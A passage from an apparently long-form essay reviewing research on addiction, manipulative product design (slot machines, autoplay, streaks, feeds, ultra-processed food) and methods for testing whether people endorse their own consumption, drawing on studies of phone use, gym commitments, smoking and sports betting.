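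Cocaine users respond to vouchers, as the trial by Higgins and colleagues showed, so the idea of a hot mode in which nothing matters except the drug is also too simple. Robinson and Berridge accept this and speak of a "motivational compulsion", an urge that still responds to rewards and threats and that a person can resist many times, but will probably give in to eventually if it comes often enough. They compare it to starvation, which makes people dream of food and stare at it. The comparison explains how a desire can be overwhelming without being a reflex. It also shows that an overwhelming desire need not be unwelcome, since a starving person doesn't object to wanting food.

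Researchers disagree about how much cues matter outside the model. Robinson and Berridge cite an analysis of many studies in which each one-unit rise in measures of cues and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use. But *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards*, a review of experiments in which drug users chose between drugs and other rewards, found that people with more severe addictions were not consistently more sensitive to cues or to punishment. The review instead attributes addiction to the high value people put on drugs compared with the alternatives. Both findings could be true, since a cue may raise everyone's chance of using drugs without explaining why some people are more severely addicted. Laboratories may also understate the effect of cues. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight until it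 nears its end.

### Brain activity and endorsement

Even perfect evidence that someone "wants" a thing without liking it would not show that she fails to endorse it. A novelist may feel driven to finish a book that she finds miserable to write, and be proud that she can't leave it alone. Liking a thing doesn't show endorsement either, since a man may feel drawn to malicious gossip and love it, yet despise himself for it. The rats that returned to the shock rod are not evidence about approval, because rats, like Frankfurt's wantons, don't approve or disapprove of what they want.

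Brain activity is also weaker evidence of compulsion than it may seem. Every desire involves the brain, including the desire to get up early and go running. When scans show that compulsive gamblers react more strongly than other people to pictures of gambling, the reaction may be a cause or a result of their gambling. Robinson and Berridge make the same point against a rival theory, which blames addiction on a shortage of dopamine receptors. Heavy drug use may itself cause that shortage. A change in the brain's response also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. In a trial of exenatide, an older relative of semaglutide, the drug reduced patients' reactivity to alcohol cues but didn't improve the main measure of their drinking.

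Claims about ordinary products need particular care. In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the popular idea that foods high in fat and sugar flood the brain with dopamine as drugs do. They scanned 50 healthy adults after an overnight fast and again after a 418-calorie vanilla milkshake. They used a tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors, so a rush of dopamine should reduce tracer binding. On average, binding didn't change after the milkshake, whereas stimulant drugs typically reduce it by 10 to 20 per cent.

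People's responses varied widely. Those whose binding fell rated the milkshake 73 out of 100 for pleasantness, compared with 48 among those whose binding rose, and they also wanted more of it. But this was an exploratory comparison of two subgroups, and across all the participants neither rating was significantly related to the dopamine response. A pilot study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, did report dopamine release. Avena, Gold and Gearhardt (2025), in *Missed signals*, argue that scans of this kind may fail to capture how addictive such foods can be. Nicotine supports their argument, because it reduces binding by only about 5 per cent and some studies have failed to detect even that. Darcey and colleagues accept that the foods could still be addictive through another mechanism. Their result is mainly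 a reason to distrust claims that a snack or an app is "like cocaine" because it involves dopamine.

For the woman with the phone, a few questions would be more useful than a brain scan. She could rate her enjoyment every ten minutes while she watches. If her ratings collapsed after the first fifteen minutes but she kept watching until one in the morning, pleasure would not explain well why she continued. She would still have to say whether she minded. The mix of good and dull videos might be part of the explanation, since she can seldom tell which kind is coming next, and rats are more strongly drawn to a signal that brings food half the time than to one that always does.

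## When does a product's design get round the user's judgement?

Slot machines mix good and dull results unpredictably, and their designers set the odds. Saying that a company designed a product to be hard to put down can mean that the design makes people use it more, makes them use it more than they intended, or harms them. Greater use alone need not be a problem, since people also use a kettle more when it is better. Most experiments on product design measure only how much people use the product.

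### Slot machines

Designers decide how often a slot machine pays out and how often it nearly does. *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) tested near misses with a simple game. Either the player or the computer picked one of six icons, and a reel spun. On one spin in six, the reel stopped with that icon on the winning line and the player won 50 pence. On two spins in six, the icon stopped one position away, which counted as a near miss. When the forty volunteers had picked the icon themselves, they rated near misses as less pleasant than clear misses, but near misses made them keener to continue. Near misses did not make them keener when the computer had picked the icon.

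Clark and colleagues suggest that players mistake luck for skill. An archer who nearly hits the target is probably improving, so has a reason to shoot again, but a near miss on a slot machine doesn't predict a later win. In a second group of 15 people, brain regions that responded to wins also responded to near misses, even when the computer had picked the icon. Activity in those regions therefore can't fully explain why players want to continue.

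A stronger wish to play doesn't necessarily mean longer play, but in earlier experiments that Clark and colleagues cite, people did play longest when about 30 per cent of spins were near misses, rather than 15 or 45 per cent. The experiments don't show that people played longer than they had meant to.

Newer slot machines let players bet on many lines at once, which creates what researchers call losses disguised as wins. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of someone who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. She has lost five cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a win. In 2010 Mike Dixon and colleagues measured novices' skin responses, a sign of arousal. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* reports that the responses to disguised losses were as strong as those to real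 wins and stronger than those to ordinary losses.

How often this happens depends heavily on the number of lines. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* reports a simulation by Harrigan and colleagues of 5,000 spins on a game called Moneystorm. The stakes below assume one credit per line.

| Lines played | Spins that paid something | Credits staked | Credits paid back |
|---|---|---|---|
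| 1 | 15.4% | 5,000 | 4,525 |
| 20 | 47.9% | 100,000 | 90,504 |

A player loses about 9.5 per cent of her stake either way. With 20 lines she gets something back three times as often, but many of those payments are smaller than her bet.

Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sounds that accompany disguised losses with negative ones. Players then treated these losses more like ordinary losses, judging by how long they paused before the next spin. This is good evidence that the presentation causes players to misread the losses. Bernheim and Rangel would accept this kind of factual mistake as a reason to discount a choice.

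But some people play without hoping to win. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing machine gamblers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). One of them, Mollie, told her that she played to keep playing, and to stay in a "machine zone" where nothing else mattered. Another said that a big win could interrupt this state. Mollie already knows that she will lose, so more honest sounds wouldn't correct any mistake of hers. Many of the gamblers Schüll met had lost far more time and money than they meant to, which is evidence of both unintended use and harm. Such fieldwork can't show how common these players are, or how much of their trouble the machines caused.

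### Autoplay, scrolling and streaks

On Netflix, the next episode starts by itself after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 regular viewers in the United States for 10 to 17 days. Half of them, chosen at random, switched autoplay off and had to press a button to start the next episode. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, which also covered the previous six months. People without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the rest, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Both groups watched more than they had before the study, perhaps because taking part reminded them of Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing less.

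The gap between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds on average, but that may have been long enough for people to notice what they were doing. One participant realised while reaching for the remote that this was the third episode. UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* reports the lead author's view that five seconds hardly lets viewers revisit their reasons for opening Netflix. Some of the lost minutes may not have been viewing, though, because several participants used Netflix to fall asleep and the records can't show who was awake.

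The experiment shows that autoplay increases use, but it is less clear whether it makes people watch more than they intend. Beforehand, 95 per cent of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix and 84 per cent thought they watched a reasonable amount, although 62 per cent were reluctant to let episodes play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. They answered without knowing how much less they had watched. The study also excluded anyone who had previously turned autoplay off, and such people may have minded it most. Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, interviewed 20 regular users and found that features of the service encouraged them to watch more than they had planned, though interviews can't measure how much more.

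Better recommendations also increase use. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) found in an experiment at Netflix that, with roughly two months' worth of improvements to the recommendation system, people watched something on 0.21 per cent more days. They may simply have found more programmes they liked. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that dull suggestions keep people hooked by making the good ones a surprise, although choosing a series is not much like swiping through short videos.

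The evidence on endless scrolling is less direct, because researchers have tended to interrupt scrolling or make it harder rather than remove it. Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025), in *Scrolling in the Deep*, studied 72 people for a week to see how their circumstances affected their response to interruptions. The paper notes that people get used to interruptions that take no account of what they are doing. *Can't Stop* (2026) reports that designers have reduced overuse of social media, and scrolling in particular, by adding friction, such as making swipes slightly harder. This shows that a small obstacle can cut scrolling, but not that the person had wanted to stop. *Can't Stop* also acknowledges that measures which cut screen time often reduce users' control over what they do.

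Notifications seem to matter less than people assume. In a randomised trial with 205 participants, turning them off for a week changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they used them. Participants felt that checking was less of a habit, but worried more about missing things. A week may be too short for an old habit to fade, so the trial doesn't rule out that notifications helped to create it.

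Streaks, which count how many times in a row somebody has done something, measurably affect people's behaviour. In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2022) ran seven studies that varied what an app's log showed. In one, everybody did four strength exercises, but the app told some people that it had not logged the last. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, 66 per cent of those with an unbroken record then chose another strength exercise, compared with 58 per cent of those with a broken one. Almost half of the participants in the research were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watch an advertisement, to save or repair a streak.

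This extra use may be what people intended. Someone learning Portuguese may install an app because she knows the streak will make her practise. But Silverman and Barasch found that people treat keeping the streak as a goal in itself. That goal could replace her original plan, so that she does the easiest lesson at 11.58 every night and learns very little.

### Likes and the pace of posting

The comparison between social media and a laboratory rat's lever has some support, at least for people who post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by about 4,000 people. Their model balances two costs. Posting again soon takes more effort, while waiting means going without likes. In a simple form, if τ is the time between posts, C is how much the effort matters to the person and R is the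 average rate at which likes arrive, then

cost = C/τ + Rτ, which is lowest when τ = √(C/R).

If C is 4 and R is 1, she should post every two days. If R rises to 4, she should post every day.

People behaved roughly as the model predicts. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18 per cent, or eight hours, shorter when likes were plentiful. To test whether likes caused the change, the researchers had 176 people post jokes and pictures for 25 minutes and varied how many likes they received. Participants waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when each post earned nine likes or fewer than when it earned ten or more.

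Lindström and colleagues say that their data do not show whether heavy use is addictive. A busker who plays more often on a street where passers-by are generous follows the same rule, and we wouldn't say that the coins had got round her judgement. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, found that the model explained the behaviour of 2,696 Twitter users better when it included habit. How often people posted depended partly on recent likes and partly on how often they had already been posting, and the most frequent posters relied more on habit. Habit is closer to the worry about judgement, since it can outlast the reason for it. But Turner and colleagues found no relation between these patterns and well-being. Neither study offers much evidence about the woman with the phone, who watches for hours without posting.

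### Ultra-processed food

In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research clinic for four weeks. Participants spent two weeks on a diet of ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed food, and could eat as much as they liked. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* notes that the researchers matched the diets for calories offered, sugar, salt, fibre and other nutrients, and that participants rated them equally pleasant. According to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, participants still ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on that diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one.

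Participants in the trial ate more and showed an early sign of harm. The trial can't show that they ate more than they intended, because they had no plan to keep to. They also seemed to want the food more without liking it more, but *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* offers a simpler explanation based on how fast they ate and how many calories each mouthful contained. People can finish soft, calorie-dense food before they feel full. If this explanation is right, the food works somewhat like autoplay, carrying people past a point where they would otherwise have stopped.

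Processing alone may not make people gain weight. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* reports a trial with 55 adults in England that compared two diets, both of which followed national nutritional advice. Participants lost 2.1 per cent of their weight in eight weeks on minimally processed food and 1.1 per cent on ultra-processed food. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (2026) discusses another trial, with 43 men living at home, in which calorie intake did not differ between the two diets, although nobody could check objectively what the men ate. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) still concludes that the trials point towards short-term harm, but cautions that they are small and last eight weeks at most.

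Researchers also disagree about whether such foods are addictive. Ashley Gearhardt and colleagues developed the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that adapts the criteria for drug dependence to eating. In 2023 they estimated that about 14 per cent of adults meet its criteria. Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues argued in 2014 that "eating addiction" would be a better name than "food addiction", because nobody had identified a substance in food that acts as nicotine does in tobacco. Gearhardt's side replies that the kind of food must matter, because people seldom lose control over foods such as lentils. The milkshake scans by Darcey and colleagues did not settle the question.

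The questionnaire asks about eating more than planned and failing to cut down, so a high score is evidence that someone eats in ways they didn't intend. It doesn't show that the manufacturer caused the problem, since people who binge for other reasons can also score highly.

### Hidden influence, indifference and exploitation

A design can increase use, even beyond what people intended, without wronging anyone. Parks and good bakeries keep people longer than they planned. Many critics say a design wrongs its users when it manipulates them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her choice. A robber who threatens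 someone with a knife doesn't manipulate his victim, because the threat is open. Open temptation also fails as manipulation on this account, because a person who sees it can allow for it.

The definition fits losses disguised as wins well. To notice that she had lost money, a novice would have to compare each payout with her bet while the machine played a fanfare. Autoplay is harder to classify, because the countdown is on the screen but viewers can't see that the feature adds 21 minutes to their day. If a hidden effect is enough to make an influence covert, a great many ordinary influences are covert. Susser and colleagues accept some of this. They think that putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria, which might lead Joe to choose fruit over cake, is plausibly manipulative, but say the benefit may justify it.

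Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt, so secrecy is not a requirement. A mother who says "Don't worry about me, I'll just sit here alone" may know that her son sees exactly what she is doing, and he may still visit. For Klenk, people manipulate when they choose a way of influencing someone without caring whether it reveals reasons to that person. He first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because the earlier word suggested laziness and manipulators may plan with great care.

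On Klenk's view, the visible countdown doesn't excuse the designer. Autoplay is manipulative, for Klenk, if a team adopts it because tests show longer sessions and would have done so whether or not viewers had any reason to keep watching. It may not be manipulative if the team adopts it because people with their hands full asked for it. Klenk is right to focus on the designer's reasons, but this test may count too many influences as manipulative. A restaurant that dims its lights to make diners linger isn't showing them a reason to order dessert, yet few of them would feel wronged.

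*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser and colleagues, that someone can be successfully manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. The viewers who wanted autoplay back are an example. Their preference would be more convincing if they still wanted autoplay after learning about the 21 minutes.

The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez instead base their case against social media companies on addiction. They argue that companies addict users through unpredictable rewards, appeals to people's desire for approval, and the removal of natural stopping points. In their view, this harms users without justification, because platforms could provide the same benefits without addicting anyone. They also consider it demeaning, because users supply the data that companies use to keep them on the platform.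 Finally, they call it exploitative, because people need the internet for work, friendship and much else, and so can't easily avoid what makes them vulnerable.

Slot machines differ on the last point, since few people need to enter a casino to do their jobs. Needing a product for work resembles the case of the man in the well, who agreed to pay a million dollars for a rope because he had no other way out. But the argument covers only people who are addicted. Bhargava and Velasquez acknowledge that researchers have used different questionnaires and that nobody can say precisely how many people are addicted. A woman who loses two hours of sleep and is otherwise fine may also have a complaint, but it would need a basis other than addiction.

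### Four tests

Novelists also try to hold people's attention. A participant in a discussion published by American Compass says that he writes to keep readers going to the next sentence and the next page, and that Facebook likewise wants people to stay with what it has made. If a thriller that keeps someone up until three in the morning is harmless fun or even an achievement, critics of feeds need to explain how feeds differ. Four tests might identify the difference.

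| Test | Gripping novel | Slot machine | Feed of short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | Hardly; readers know what a cliffhanger is | Partly; fanfares make some losses look like wins | Partly; users see the scrolling but not why each video comes next |
| Are stopping points removed? | No, though cliffhangers weaken them | Yes, until the money runs out | Yes |
| Does wanting outrun liking? | Sometimes | Near misses have this effect in the laboratory | Possibly; viewing time can't show it |
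| Does the seller profit when users' own plans fail? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if it sells advertising |

Hidden influence does not separate the three well. Mollie understood her machine, while a skilled novelist uses many techniques that readers never notice. Wanting without liking does not separate them well either. A reader may race through the last hundred pages of a bad thriller just to learn who the murderer is, and her only grievance against the author is that the book was bad.

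Stopping points are more informative. A chapter ending gives the reader a moment to decide whether to go on, even if the author has done everything possible to keep her reading. The autoplay experiment suggests that such moments change what people do. But leaving out stopping points isn't wrong in itself. Radio stations play one song after another, and most listeners would hate to have to approve each one. The omission matters more when people tend to have a plan that a pause would have helped them keep.

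A company has a financial motive to leave out the pause if it earns more when people keep going. A thriller's publisher has usually been paid before the reader opens the book, and earns nothing extra if she finishes it at three in the morning. That depends on the contract, though. Amazon's subscription library pays authors by the page read, which gives them more reason to keep readers up. Netflix charges its ad-free subscribers the same fee however long they watch, so it gains from their late nights only if viewing makes them less likely to cancel. On its cheaper plan with advertising, longer viewing also gives it more advertisements to sell. A feed that sells advertising earns more from the woman's second hour, whether or not she meant to watch it. *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect During Multiline and Single-Line Slot Machine Play* cites an estimate that problem gamblers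 provide about 24 per cent of the revenue from government-sponsored gambling in Ontario, and a larger share of the revenue from slot machines.

The case against a design is strongest when the seller profits from people's failure to keep their plans and the design makes that failure more likely. A gym that profits from members who pay and never come meets only the first condition, because it didn't make them stay at home. Slot machines that disguise losses come closest to meeting both, although the experiments on them don't measure players' plans. For feeds, it is easier to show that the company profits from failed plans than that the design makes them more likely.

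Unlike a novelist, a company that runs a feed can also see when each person leaves and test changes to what comes next. Suppose it learns that a short pause after every twentieth video helps people stop when they had planned to, and that they are glad of it the next day. If it leaves out the pause because sessions would be shorter, it can no longer say that it is only giving the woman what she wants.

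## How can one test whether people endorse what they do?

The company in that example would have to find out whether viewers were glad to have stopped. It could ask them, but people may say whatever sounds sensible. It could see whether they would pay for the pause, but paying is another choice, and choices alone don't reveal approval. Researchers have tried both approaches in studies of phone use, smoking, exercise and betting.

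### Ideal use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults whether they had used their smartphones too much, too little or the right amount over the past three weeks. About 42 per cent said the right amount, and only 0.5 per cent said too little. Those who said too much would ideally have used their phones 34 per cent less on average.

People can name an ideal without giving anything up. A woman can wish she used her phone less without considering what she would do instead, or because she has often read that phones are bad for people. But the question may also miss people who want a change. When Allcott and colleagues later let some participants set time limits for individual apps, 89 per cent set limits that would have reduced their earlier use. If these people resembled the whole sample, nearly a third of them restricted an app though they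 had not complained about their phone use. Some may have been content with their phone use in general but unhappy about one app. On average, participants wanted to cut their Facebook use by 22 per cent but didn't want to change how much they used maps or email. More specific questions are therefore likely to be more informative, and researchers who audit ranking algorithms ask people about individual posts.

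### Desire and conflict through the day

Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2012) recorded people's desires in daily life by giving 205 adults devices that beeped at intervals for a week. Participants reported 7,827 desires and said how strong each one was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they tried to resist it, and whether they acted on it. Most desires caused little trouble. When people tried to resist, they failed most often with desires to use media and to work.

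With this method, people can report failing to resist work even if they don't disapprove of working. A father who answers emails at his daughter's birthday party may believe he should put the phone away. Or he may believe that the emails matter more, and be trying to stop only because his wife is glaring at him. He would report a conflict and a failure to resist in both cases, but he disapproves of what he is doing only in the first.

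The method can also miss people who aren't thinking about what they are doing. Someone who has been watching one video after another without considering whether to stop has no conflict to report. If the beep makes her consider it, the researchers have changed what they wanted to observe. Allcott and colleagues also sent participants three text messages a week, some of which asked whether they had used their phones mindlessly in the past day. That question can detect inattention only if people realize afterwards that they weren't paying attention.

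### Regret

Regret is easier to ask about, because people have already seen the results. In a 2004 paper, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues reported a survey of more than 8,000 smokers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. About 90 per cent agreed that they would not start smoking if they had their lives over again.

This is good evidence that few smokers endorse having started, but weaker evidence that they want to stop. A man who has smoked for thirty years may wish he had never started and still think that quitting now would be more trouble than it is worth. Regret also depends on luck. The woman who watched videos until one in the morning may regret it if she has a hard day at work, but forget about it if her shift is cancelled. Researchers also usually ask about what people did, not what they refrained from doing. If she had put the phone down and lain awake until two, she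 might have regretted that instead.

In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, participants judged only afterwards how far they had overrun their plans for social media. A researcher could avoid this weakness by asking the woman how long she means to watch before she opens the app, and then timing her. The researcher could ask her the next day, and again a month later, whether she regrets the time she spent.

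### Payments and limits

Allcott and colleagues tested whether people's complaints about their phones matched their behaviour. They recruited participants in spring 2020 through advertisements that didn't mention phone use, and had them install software that recorded which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for 153 minutes a day.

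A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of these apps over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39 per cent reduction. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

The lasting effect shows that phone use is partly a habit, but not that the habit was unwelcome. If someone paid a keen singer to miss three weeks of choir practice, she might attend less often afterwards even though she loves singing. The participants' views of their own phone use are more relevant. Those who were paid came to see their use as closer to their ideal, and the further reduction they said they wanted shrank by about nine percentage points. If they had badly missed the apps, they would more likely have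 said that they now used their phones too little. They also reported concentrating better, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

Participants had learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who planned ahead like Becker and Murphy's rational addict would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Their early reduction was only about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for such a planner, although when asked, they correctly forecast that the effect of the payments would last.

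In a separate part of the experiment, 60 per cent of the participants, again chosen at random, could set daily time limits for each app. A change to a limit took effect only the next day. When people reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Nobody was paid to set limits. Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits used the six kinds of app 22 minutes less a day than those who couldn't, or 16 per cent less. They were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for another three weeks. Economists take this as a sign that people want to avoid temptation, like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner who pays to avoid a menu with burgers on it. However, people spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone.

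### From 24 minutes to 31 per cent

From these results Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use they studied. They assume that in the moment a person acts as if an hour on the apps were worth γ dollars more than she would think it worth in advance. This has much the same effect as present bias. They also assume that past use leaves a habit, s, which makes further use more attractive:

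s(next period) = ρ(s + x).

Here x is her use in a three-week period, and ρ determines how much of the habit carries over to the next period.

The payments made an hour of use $2.50 more expensive and reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If the limits removed temptation completely, temptation had increased use by as much as lowering the price of an hour by about $1.09 would.

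The fading effect of the payments, from 56 minutes to 19 to 12, shows how strong the habit is and how long it lasts. The estimates imply that when someone's use is steady, the habit left by each minute of daily use adds another 0.49 minutes. Removing temptation therefore reduces use by 24.3 minutes at first. The weaker habit then takes off another 0.49 × 24.3 = 11.9 minutes, which weakens the habit further, and so on:

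24.3 + 11.9 + 5.8 + … = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day.

Forty-eight minutes is 31 per cent of the original 153.

So the experiment directly supports only about half of this figure, and the rest is a projection of what would happen if the habit went on weakening. If the projection were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

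The estimate could also be too low, because the limits probably did not remove all temptation. People often extended the limits they chose, which would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if they had always kept to them. Most of the paper's alternative calculations give a larger share than 31 per cent.

The average hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song published in June 2026, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Someone in the first group could reasonably object if she read in a newspaper that a third of her time on social media was unwanted.

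The brief also lists reasons for caution. The study took place at the start of the pandemic, when people were using their phones more, though participants' answers about 2019 suggest that their self-control problems were about as large then. Short videos have since become far more common. The participants were volunteers and didn't represent American adults, but adjusting for their age, sex and other characteristics raises the estimate. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and without that guidance, the limits would probably have had less effect. No participant was under 18. The model also ignores how one person's use draws in other people.

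The 31 per cent is the share of use that people would give up if they could decide in advance, so it counts as unendorsed only if that decision deserves more weight than the one they make at the time. People may also lose little on balance from this use. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and they accept that someone can use a product more than she would like and still gain a great deal from it.

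### Money at stake

A time limit is a mild commitment device. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher one with a bank in the Philippines. The bank's staff approached smokers in the street. A smoker could open an account with 50 pesos, about a dollar, and add to it for six months. He then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned his money without interest if he passed and gave it to charity if he failed.

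Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer accepted it, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Giné and colleagues compared everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, so the results don't merely reflect keen quitters being more likely to accept. They gave both groups a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass, over a third above the control group's rate.

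The people who signed staked their own money on quitting, which is better evidence that they wanted to quit than a survey answer. The 89 per cent who refused weren't necessarily content to smoke, since they may have expected to fail, distrusted the bank or had no money to spare. Failing the test doesn't show that a wish to quit was insincere, either. Two-thirds of the people who signed lost their deposits, and some of them said they had at least spent less on cigarettes.

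The bank also sent staff to collect deposits from most of these customers every week. The research network J-PAL notes in *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the visits. A man who hands 20 pesos to a collector at his door may be acting more out of politeness than a desire to quit.

People can also choose commitments that harm them. *When Commitment Fails* reports an experiment in which people on low incomes could open a savings account and choose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of the customers abandoned their plans and lost money. Perhaps the penalties they chose were too small to keep them to the plan. They may have sincerely wanted to save but misjudged what it would take.

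### Contradictory commitments

Politeness and misjudgement may also explain why people accept such offers. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so it seems to appeal only to someone who wants a push to exercise. Forty-nine per cent chose it, as did 64 per cent when the threshold was 8 visits and 32 per cent when it was 16.

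Carrera and colleagues then offered members contracts that paid $80 if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these too. At each threshold, nearly half of those who accepted the contract to go more often also accepted the one to go less often, although nobody can sensibly want to be pushed both above and below, say, 12 visits.

These people probably did not misread the question. The form underlined the difference between the two contracts, and members who expected to make frequent visits thought they were more likely to meet the higher target and less likely to stay under the lower one. Carrera and colleagues suggest instead that people misjudge the value of an unfamiliar contract, or feel that the researchers want them to accept it. Either would lead some people to accept both contracts.

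Another result supports this. In the later rounds of the study, the researchers showed some members their own past attendance and told them that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made their forecasts more realistic, and their acceptance of a contract to exercise fell by 8 percentage points. Acceptance should have risen if people accept commitments because they know they have a problem. These members may have seen more clearly that they were likely to miss the target and lose the $80, so refusing a contract can also be a sign of self-knowledge.

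A contract's effect on behaviour also doesn't show that people endorse the change. Carrera and colleagues assigned the contract for 12 visits to some gym members regardless of whether they had wanted it. It raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4 among those who hadn't. The $80 at stake gave members a good reason to go whether or not they approved of exercise.

Carrera and colleagues prefer to measure how much people would pay for an incentive. With a payment of $1 per visit, members expected to go 12.92 times on average and so earn $12.92, but they valued the incentive at $18.30. The extra $5.38 suggests that they wanted the push to exercise as well as the money. Some of it may be politeness again, because people may like to seem interested in any incentive to exercise. So the researchers also measured how much more people would pay as the incentive rose from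 $1 to higher amounts, since a fixed amount of politeness would cancel out. On that stricter measure, members still valued an extra visit by their future selves at $1.78.

This criticism has less force against the phone study. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who set tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. When the researchers used the method that Carrera and colleagues prefer, which is based on how people value a payment for using the apps less, they found even larger self-control problems than the limits had suggested. Politeness may still have played a part in the guided surveys, but it alone is unlikely to make someone keep a limit on her phone for weeks after the last survey.

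### Bettors who expect to break even

Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, applied the same method to 444 Americans who bet on sports often. The participants connected their betting accounts to the study, so the researchers didn't have to rely on their memories. The study measured how much they valued a bonus of $6 for every $10 by which they lowered their average daily betting over 30 days. They were willing to pay 12 per cent more for it than they would have been without self-control problems. According to a summary of the research, Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), the average bettor would therefore pay 0.7 cents to bet a dollar less. Only 20 per cent said they bet too much.

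None of these questions would detect the bettors' bigger problem, which was that on average they expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet. A man might say that he bets the right amount, feels no conflict about it and has no use for limits. By every test so far he endorses his betting, but he may do so only because he thinks it costs him nothing.

Before asking people what they endorse, a researcher has to give them the relevant facts and check whether they believe those facts apply to them. Brown and colleagues showed some participants their past returns, but this didn't lower their forecasts. The participants already remembered fairly accurately how they had done, and expected to do better in future.

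Many participants who knew they had self-control problems also refused to set betting limits, mainly because they weren't sure how much they would want to bet. A man who likes football may refuse a limit because he doesn't want to be locked out on the night of the final, and still wish he bet less on ordinary weekends.

### Are smokers happier when smoking costs more?

In a 2005 paper, Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan looked at how smokers feel when cigarettes become more expensive. They matched cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada with surveys of how happy people said they were. Since everyone's happiness might change when a tax changes, they compared people whose characteristics made them likely to smoke with people who were unlikely to. Higher taxes made the likely smokers happier relative to the others.

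Like the British evidence on tobacco taxes, this counts against the idea that smokers are carrying out consistent plans. But states may also ban smoking in restaurants or run health campaigns when they raise cigarette taxes, and those measures could affect smokers' happiness too.

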